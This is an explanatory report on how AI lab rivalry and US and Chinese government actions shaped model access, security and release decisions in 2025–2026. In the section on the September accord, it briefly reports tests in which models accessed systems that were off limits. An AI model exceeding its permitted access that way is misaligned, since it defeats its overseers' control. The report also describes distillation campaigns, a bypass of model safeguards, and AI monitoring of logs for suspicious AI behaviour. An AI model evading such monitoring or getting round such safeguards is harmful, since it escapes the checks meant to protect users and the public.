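Anthropic, the American lab that develops the Claude models, already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies got round the ban through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) extended the ban to organisations anywhere that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China. An expert quoted by TRT World called this the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company.

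Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. According to The Decoder, it also feared that these companies would use Claude to improve their own models by distillation. DeepSeek may have hardened Anthropic's attitude. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for technological sanctions on China, particularly after DeepSeek's model stunned Silicon Valley. But Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned firms came about eight months later and extended an older policy.

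The ban was still a form of denial aimed at a rival country, and no law required it. The American government adopted a very similar ownership test in its Affiliates Rule 25 days later. Until then, a private company was applying a stricter test to its Chinese customers than the chip rules applied to Chinese chip buyers.

The dispute over distillation became public on 23 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could plausibly send that many messages, so counting messages per account would not reliably expose such a campaign. The figures come from Anthropic, and they don't show how much the Chinese models learned from the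 exchanges.

Distillation is hard to stop because the copier receives the same text as an honest customer. A lab can make its answers less informative, but that also makes them less useful to paying customers. It can instead check who its customers are and look for accounts that behave alike, so disputes about copying lead to closer surveillance of users. Anthropic had not always treated distillation as a safety problem. In October 2024 it dropped protection against distillation from its basic security standard because it judged that the models under that standard were not yet dangerous enough to need it. It also accepts distillation as a legitimate method, which labs routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models.

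### Guarding the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, rather than the portion that distillation would copy. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to guard the weights of more dangerous models. Employees would get access only for a limited time and with other people's approval, and the company would plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

Anthropic has since both loosened and tightened these protections. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it decided that the stricter standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. But in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, it planned to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for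 suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems.

The July policy also increased secrecy inside the company. Anthropic had previously promised to share its complete internal risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest see a version with some material removed. Anthropic attributed the change to the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth.

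Rivalry is hard to separate from danger here, because a foreign government that stole a model would be both a competitor and a possible attacker. Anthropic suggests that labs could be less secretive if they accepted an industry-wide safety regime that outsiders could trust, because they would no longer have to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

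On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It had not built Mythos specially for hacking, but a model that writes code very well is also good at finding flaws in other people's code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples:

- Mythos found a way to crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years.
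- It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
- It combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

Anthropic then set up Project Glasswing to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Its 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which Anthropic published on 2 June, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. By then, checking each flaw,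 reporting it and installing a repair were harder than finding it.

There is good evidence that the danger was real. Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and Mythos was the first to complete it. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote on launch day that the restriction sounded necessary to him (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

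Anthropic's launch partners for Mythos included Google, which develops the competing Gemini models. This also suggests that Anthropic was not mainly trying to keep Mythos from its commercial rivals. But Anthropic presented the model as a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, and it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Competition seems to explain the hurry better than it explains the restriction, since a lab that expected no rival could have given defenders as long as they needed.

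Project Glasswing gave Anthropic's managers the unusual authority to decide which bank or water company would get the best available tool for finding its own security weaknesses. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying for access. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects.

### OpenAI's version of vetted access

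OpenAI had begun vetting users two months before Mythos. It launched the vetting programme, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), on 5 February with GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first model OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The programme therefore began as a response to the abilities of OpenAI's own model, although the company also expected many developers to offer models with similar skills soon.

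OpenAI's next steps look more like a response to Anthropic. On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer requests from security workers. It also announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that no one should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It did not name Anthropic, but the contrast with Anthropic's project, which had about 50 partners, was clear. OpenAI competed by offering wider access, though it still vetted users.

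GPT-5.5 followed in late April, and GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May. OpenAI trained the Cyber version mainly to be more permissive, and did not intend it to be much more capable. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a flaw in some web software, already public, to explain the three levels of access:

- **The ordinary GPT-5.5** refuses to write code that exploits the flaw, and offers to help detect or repair it.
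- **GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access** writes the attack and tries it on a demonstration server, but it won't attack a live address.
- **GPT-5.5-Cyber** will also prepare an attack on a live address, for professionals who have permission to test the system.

GPT-5.5 completed the British institute's simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos in 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The difference is not meaningful with so few attempts, so a model about as skilled as Mythos had gone on general sale a little over two weeks after Anthropic withheld its own. The public version refuses much dangerous work, so Anthropic's restraint still had some value. But defenders' head start now depended partly on how hard OpenAI's refusals were to bypass.

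Anthropic soon moved towards OpenAI's approach. On 2 June it wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, with cautious filters that also blocked some legitimate security work, and limited Mythos 5 to approved users. The US government ordered it to suspend both models for a time. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply from any paid plan, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. The Glasswing partners moved into this programme.

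Anthropic treats biology similarly. Under its July policy, it filters requests that could help someone with a basic scientific education to make a chemical or biological weapon, but exempts trusted users. When it released Mythos 5.2 in November, it invited biomedical research organisations to apply for access too (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic adopted these measures because of what the models could do, and there is little sign that a competitor prompted them.

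### Safeguards that depend on competitors

A lab that adds safeguards while its rivals don't may lose customers without making the world much safer. OpenAI addressed this in April 2025 in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to measure and limit severe risks. If another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It would first have to:

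- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

The clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025). Its rationale is that one more unguarded model adds little danger once another is available. That may be true of a single lab, but if several labs each stayed only slightly above the least careful one, safeguards across the industry could fall step by step. The teams in the 2013 race model of Armstrong and colleagues undercut each other similarly. OpenAI's third condition should prevent a large drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. The company's *Preparedness Framework* lets its leadership approve or reject safety recommendations, with oversight from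 a board committee.

In its announcements about its cyber models in February, April and May 2026, OpenAI described additional safeguards and did not mention any adjustment of this kind. On 28 May OpenAI (2026) said the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

Anthropic has gone about it differently. Under its earlier policies it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached a dangerous level of ability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. By Anthropic's own account, that promise applied whatever other labs did. On 24 February 2026, the day after it accused the three Chinese labs of distillation, it replaced the promise with commitments that depend on competitors:

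| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All its leading competitors have strong safeguards | To match or exceed theirs, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

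The first two commitments cover only models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. In the first situation, the delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", which is also how the leader behaves in the 2013 model. The second commitment suits a trust dilemma.

The table doesn't cover the case where a careless competitor is close behind, which is where the race model predicts the most danger. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

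Anthropic fears that one careful lab will pause while reckless ones overtake it, but according to the July policy this situation "has not yet arisen". The company therefore hasn't had to lower a safeguard in response to a particular rival, but it gave up its unconditional promise because it expected rivals to be careless. Semafor quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". American physicists also acted on a forecast about a rival in 1940, but they responded to the threat they expected from Germany by tightening control.

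The rewrite also added some safety oversight. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and has to show some of them, almost uncut, to outside experts. It asks these experts to comment publicly, which could embarrass the company, but they cannot stop a release. Six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic withheld Mythos, which suggests that a weaker promise doesn't always lead to more reckless behaviour. Relying on that would be risky, because the old promise was meant to bind the company when restraint hurt its business.

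Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, warning that it might not adopt the measures unless other organisations adopted similar ones. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubt that any one company could slow development without regulation. Their doubts are plausible, but they also give an excuse to companies that would rather not slow down.

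### Chinese open weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Competition can also lead a lab to give up control of its model. Several Chinese labs publish the weights of their best models, so a company abroad can use one without sending data to China. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb and DoorDash, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

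Publishing weights makes vetted access impossible, because the developer can't check who downloads the model or monitor how they use it. Labs may also publish weights only while they need to win users. Alibaba had published the weights of many of its models, but in mid-November it launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without them.

Moonshot, one of the labs Anthropic had accused, took a precaution that works even for an open-weight model. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, so that the model would learn less about hacking. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Users can also restore some of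 the missing knowledge by training the published weights further.

Even so, Moonshot accepted a lower score to limit misuse while in a close race. Chinese state rules may have influenced the decision, but it is still evidence that competition doesn't always lead labs to drop safeguards. The lower score probably did Moonshot little commercial harm, since by early December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a general index of AI progress.

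### What competition changed

The clearest effect of competition between labs has been more secrecy. OpenAI gave competition as its main reason for not disclosing how it made GPT-4, and fear of theft has since led Anthropic to limit what its employees may know. Rivalry has also led labs to deny access to their models, at least towards China, though the ban on Chinese-owned customers was partly a judgement about China's government. Commercial competition can just as easily reduce both secrecy and restrictions on access, as it does when a lab publishes its model weights because it needs users more than it needs to protect its lead.

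None of these steps gave officials power over a release, so competition between labs did not by itself increase state direction of AI development. Anthropic did discuss Mythos's capabilities with the US government, and its decision to withhold the model gave officials a reason to ask who should make such decisions.

Competition weakened the promises behind the labs' safety oversight. Anthropic stopped promising to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements. But the labs' testing and user vetting became stricter over the same period, mostly because the models had become dangerous. OpenAI would have had reason to vet the users of GPT-5.3-Codex even without competitors, although it could then have taken much longer to widen access.

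## How the US government took a role in releasing AI models in 2026

At the start of 2026, American AI labs decided for themselves when to release a model. By July the US government had forced two models off the market for 18 days and asked OpenAI to hold back a third. Officials relied on purchasing rules, an executive order, export licensing and informal requests, without any new law from Congress.

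| Date | Measure | Legal basis | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Two procurement statutes | Courts struck down one label and upheld the other |
| 2 June | Executive order invites labs to give officials early access to models | The president's general powers | Officials wrote a framework |
| 12 June | Commerce Department requires a licence for foreigners to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law | Withdrawn on 30 June |
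| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at officials' request | None | Officials cleared a full launch in July |
| August | Framework for reviewing new models | The June order | Still unpublished in mid-October |
| 29 September | Accord on safety controls with six companies | None | First deadlines fall on 31 December |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department did not accept that a supplier could rule out legal uses.

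On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly punished Anthropic over the disagreement. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using the company's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth's department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term that usually suggests a supplier might tamper with what it sells.

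Anthropic's competitor OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out. Competition between labs gave the Pentagon more power over each of them, because it could replace one with another.

The department had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first label in March and ruled against the government in August. She wrote that officials could not impose penalties "based principally on Anthropic's critique" of the administration, as reported in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

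The second label is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026). In April the judges declined to suspend the label, after weighing a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September they upheld it by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (both quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

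That reasoning could apply to many AI developers besides Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every AI developer trains its own models, and most train them to refuse some requests.

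On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but other agencies may still buy it.

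The dispute was about who sets the limits on a model's use, and it was not prompted by a foreign rival's actions. It gave officials no say over what Anthropic sold to the public. They gained that say with Mythos, the model Anthropic withheld in April because of its hacking ability.

### The executive order of 2 June

The White House withdrew a first version of its order on frontier models in late May. The Hoover Institution describes the final order as a scaled-back version of an earlier draft. The draft proposed government access to new models for 90 days before release, and the final order cut this to at most 30 days.

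Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts.
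3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Participation is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or government approval before release. But the 30 days run only until the first partners get the model, and the order does not limit how long the partner stage may last before public release. It also does not specify what should happen if officials conclude that a model is dangerous.

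The order adds some safety oversight, but only for hacking. It doesn't require tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Choosing the NSA also creates a conflict of interest, because the agency breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports that the NSA was already using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. The NSA is also part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic three months earlier.

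### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government resorted to compulsion ten days after the voluntary system began. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to approved users. Amazon's security researchers then reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the next 24 hours as a scramble.

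At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either model, in the United States or abroad. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

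Anthropic disputed both the government's reason for the directive and its method. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that models already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report showed. It added that American and British government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that no developer could yet make a model impossible to misuse. It argued that if one narrow flaw justified a recall, no lab could release a model.

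Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. The government has not published its evidence, and Rasser notes that it is unclear whether an outside party checked Amazon's findings.

The government then reopened access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. The Commerce Department's approval of the list was a change from April, when Anthropic's managers had chosen who could use Mythos.

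On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available to the public again. He cited a new assessment of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the June letter and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

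### Can using a model be an export?

American export law can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If a company in California shows a controlled chip design to a French engineer on its staff, the law treats this as an export to France. This is called a deemed export, and it can require a licence, just as sending the design to France would.

The government can apply that idea to Fable 5 only if export law covers the model and using it over the internet counts as receiving it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why lawyers doubt both.

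Export law controls "technology", which it defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick's letter did not identify the item. Even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had applied to models' weights, not to the models themselves.

The second condition is harder to meet. A person who types a question into Fable 5 receives text, while the model stays on a server. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June. The pending Remote Access Security Act would hardly be necessary if BIS already had the power to regulate remote use.

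The government's best argument is that a model can give users information that export law controls, even when its weights are not transferred. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. This is a good reason to block particular answers and users, but a weaker reason to require a licence before a Canadian lawyer can ask the model about a contract.

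Lutnick also relied on a rule against exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave him some factual basis for doing so, but it knows of no earlier case in which the government used such a rule to require licences worldwide.

No court has decided these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's powers. It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The Commerce Department could therefore send another such letter. Its November 2026 rule on renting AI chips abroad also treats remote use as something the department can license.

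### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before its planned launch. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model only to a small group of partners, and that it had given officials the partners' names. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" for users. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

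The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, but no public evidence shows that anyone threatened OpenAI. The company described the limit as a short-term step towards wider access. The request affected its customers much as an order would have.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework the June order called for was complete, but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration discussed it with companies the next day but did not publish it. More than two months later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not tell which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether a lab that takes part may share its models with foreign governments. The answer to the last question could affect Britain's AI Security Institute,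 which has tested several American models.

Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, argues that these steps together amount to "de facto licensing", though no single one does. He argues that the president now controls what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

The term "licensing system" fits June and July, when officials decided when Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 could reach the public, better than the months since. A licensing system normally has a formal decision and a penalty for releasing without one, and it is not publicly known whether the August framework has either. The framework is a testing programme if labs can safely ignore it, but it works like a licence, whatever its text provides, if they expect another letter like Anthropic's.

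The secrecy may also distort competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published. The companies that have read it are large, and officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Small developers that haven't seen the framework's thresholds can't plan for them. One argument for keeping the hacking tests secret is that published tests would be easier to cheat, but this doesn't apply to the rules on who must do what and when.

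### The September accord

The White House took a more open approach on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that under the accord, each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have independent directors oversee the arrangement.

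On 3 December the companies met members of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had announced in October. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by then.

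The accord comes closest of the 2026 measures to pure safety oversight. It covers biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, and it gives officials no power over a release. It is also the easiest to ignore, because companies hire their own auditors and Trump described it only as morally binding. Before the signing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which their models accessed systems that were off limits. Those accidents are a more likely cause of the accord than anything a competitor or China did.

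### Why officials shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Lutnick's stated reason was fear of foreign military intelligence. His letter named China and Russia, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. But the regulation he used applies only to military intelligence, so he would have had to give that reason whatever his motive was. The licence requirement also applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese army unit, and Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-owned companies. According to the Cairo Review essay, secret information may have shown Chinese access to Mythos, but this is unlikely to have been the main reason.

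The reported problem fits a fear of criminals better than a fear of foreign intelligence services, because a way past a model's safeguards is probably more useful to a ransomware gang than to a service with its own skilled hackers. The executive order issued ten days earlier had told the attorney general to prioritise action against people who use AI to break into computers, and it named rural hospitals and community banks as places to protect. But a licence requirement for foreigners does not restrict American criminals, who lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

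This mismatch makes more sense if officials mainly wanted the models switched off while they investigated. The White House had just disclaimed any power to license releases, and no statute lets an agency recall an AI model, but export law let officials issue an order that took effect the same evening.

Amazon's warning explains the timing better than either fear does. The company's motives are unclear, because it develops its own AI models but has also invested heavily in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, so a shutdown cost it money too. There is no public evidence that it asked for one. Rasser objects to the procedure, since the government shut down one private company's product because of another's claims, possibly without anyone having checked them.

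Some people saw the letter as another attack on a company the administration disliked. During the Pentagon dispute, a senior official, Emil Michael, had called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex". Judge Lin later found that the February and March measures were retaliation. The administration also sent Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties, while it had made a request to OpenAI. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although Anthropic considered it capable of the same things.

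However, the Commerce Department lifted the controls within three weeks, and officials also held back OpenAI's model, which makes a grudge a less likely motive. The Center for American Progress, which distrusts the administration, accepts that another president might have done something similar. Hostility may have made the response harsher, but the reported flaw and the lack of a milder legal tool are enough to explain why officials intervened.

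These events don't strongly support the idea that a rival's surprise leads to control, because the surprise came from an American lab. China supplied a legal justification and raised the stakes, but nothing it did that spring prompted the order. The control was also short-lived, although officials were still deciding on GPT-5.6's release a week after lifting the control.

### The path to nationalisation

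Nationalisation usually means that a government takes ownership of a company. The Cairo Review essay argues that for AI labs ownership matters less than who decides whether to release a model, and that a government can take over that decision gradually. It describes four stages:

1. **Visibility.** Labs report on their models, their large computing clusters and any accidents. President Biden's order of 2023 began this by using the Defense Production Act of 1950 to demand safety-test results.
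2. **Conditional permission.** The government gains a say over dangerous releases, the publication of weights and who may use the most capable models.
3. **Operational integration.** Labs develop classified versions, come to depend on defence contracts and give the government priority on computing power.
4. **Hard nationalisation.** The government takes over a lab, either because the earlier stages have failed or because of a crisis.

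The letter of 12 June and the delay to GPT-5.6 belong to the second stage. The essay concludes that "soft nationalization is already underway", but predicts that the labs will remain private and end up rather like defence contractors. A government takeover would mean years of argument about compensation, competition law and the Constitution.

The US government could take a larger role if a model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, as Mythos arguably did, if officials learn of a major advance too late, if the armed forces come to depend on AI models, or if China makes a breakthrough. Only the last of these requires a foreign rival, though rivalry would also give the armed forces a reason to rely on AI.

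The scheme makes the process look more orderly than it has been. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which partly reversed the first stage before the second began. The Pentagon was well into the third stage with Anthropic when it expelled the company. In May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined its voluntary testing programme, then took the announcement down. These episodes look more like a series of quarrels and improvised deals than a plan. The essay partly concedes this when it predicts that control will grow through "ad hoc crisis response".

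In June, Trump also expressed interest in public stakes in leading AI labs. The government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. A minority stake would give the government a financial interest in a lab's success, and possibly a reason to treat it leniently or hold back its competitors.

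According to the essay, cloud companies could also become unofficial regulators of labs that are their customers and competitors. The labs rent much of their computing power from a few of these companies, so the companies are well placed to notice a problem and report it, as Amazon did.

Strict American rules also have a commercial cost because they give foreign buyers a reason to buy from other countries, as they did with encryption and satellites. A foreign business that relied on Fable 5 lost access overnight because of a letter it could not read or appeal. The US government can't cut off an open-weight model that a business has already downloaded, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

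The essay also criticizes Anthropic for claiming both that advanced AI needs strong safeguards and that the United States must stay decisively ahead of China. Chinese officials who hear both claims will tend to treat American safety rules as part of the competition. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested an international body, modelled on the IAEA, that might include China. It would give both governments somewhere to discuss thresholds and accidents before either took full control of its labs.

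### A review agency or less state control

Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security risks of frontier models. It would have its own emergency powers, safeguards against political and industry influence, enough money to test models, and eventually agreements with allies to accept one another's reviews. In a case like Amazon's, the agency could have checked the claim before anyone acted and perhaps ordered a repair instead of a shutdown.

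The usual objection is that companies or politicians would capture the agency. Rasser replies that this already happened without one in June, when a private company's unverified claim reached a cabinet secretary and decided the outcome within a day. That example shows a problem with the present arrangement, but not that an agency would be independent. Congress could create another agency with a conflict of interest, as the Atomic Energy Commission had for many years.

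The Center for American Progress, one of the administration's sharpest critics, puts more emphasis on limiting the president. It would allow temporary restrictions on a model but require disclosure and access to the courts, and possibly let Congress overrule the decision. It regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. Anthropic, the company that officials shut down, also accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, as long as a statute sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Both organizations want the government to have this power but object to how officials used it.

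Others, including the free-market R Street Institute, argue against state control. One argument is constitutional. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who considers the First Amendment the source of the most important legal questions in AI and wants to find cases showing that making, distributing and using frontier models is protected expression. Daniel Bernstein's encryption case left a similar question about code unsettled. American courts have sometimes allowed officials to license expression in advance, but they expect clear criteria and prompt review by a judge. A secret framework would have trouble meeting that standard, though a published statute might meet it.

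Another argument is that control over releases is too valuable to trust to any politician. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one political party early access to a new model, or delays one company's release to help another company that the president's family has invested in. Officials could also demand changes to a model's answers on political questions before approving it, and if the process were secret, nobody else would know.

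These dangers are real, and they are worst when officials have wide discretion and publish nothing, as is the case now. They are a weaker objection to a narrow statute that names the risks, sets a deadline and lets a lab go to court. Opponents of such a law would need to explain how not having one protects the labs, since officials shut down two models in June without it.

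## China's controls on its own AI companies

Chinese AI companies already worked under closer state supervision than American ones, with strict content rules and a licensing system. Since 2025 their government has also restricted what they may share, sell or move abroad. The new controls followed a Chinese success, so they are a useful test of the idea that governments tighten control because a rival has alarmed them.

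### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model nearly as good as the best American ones. It surprised Washington, and *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, suggests that it surprised China's leaders too. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Beijing had kept its regulation flexible to help Chinese companies catch up. R1 suggested that they had largely caught up.

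Beijing at first responded mostly with encouragement. Leaders invited AI founders to high-level Communist Party meetings, urged local governments to use AI in critical infrastructure, and promised to improve the country's AI laws.

The government also became more protective of its experts. According to news reports in early 2025, officials advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States. Reports in May 2026 described wider requirements for AI staff to get approval before going abroad. The scope of these limits is uncertain, since the evidence comes mainly from the press. They are a form of secrecy, because foreign companies and governments can't easily recruit or question researchers who stay in China. When a country's researchers succeed, its government naturally has more reason to guard them as well as encourage them.

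### The Manus deal and the talks of summer 2026

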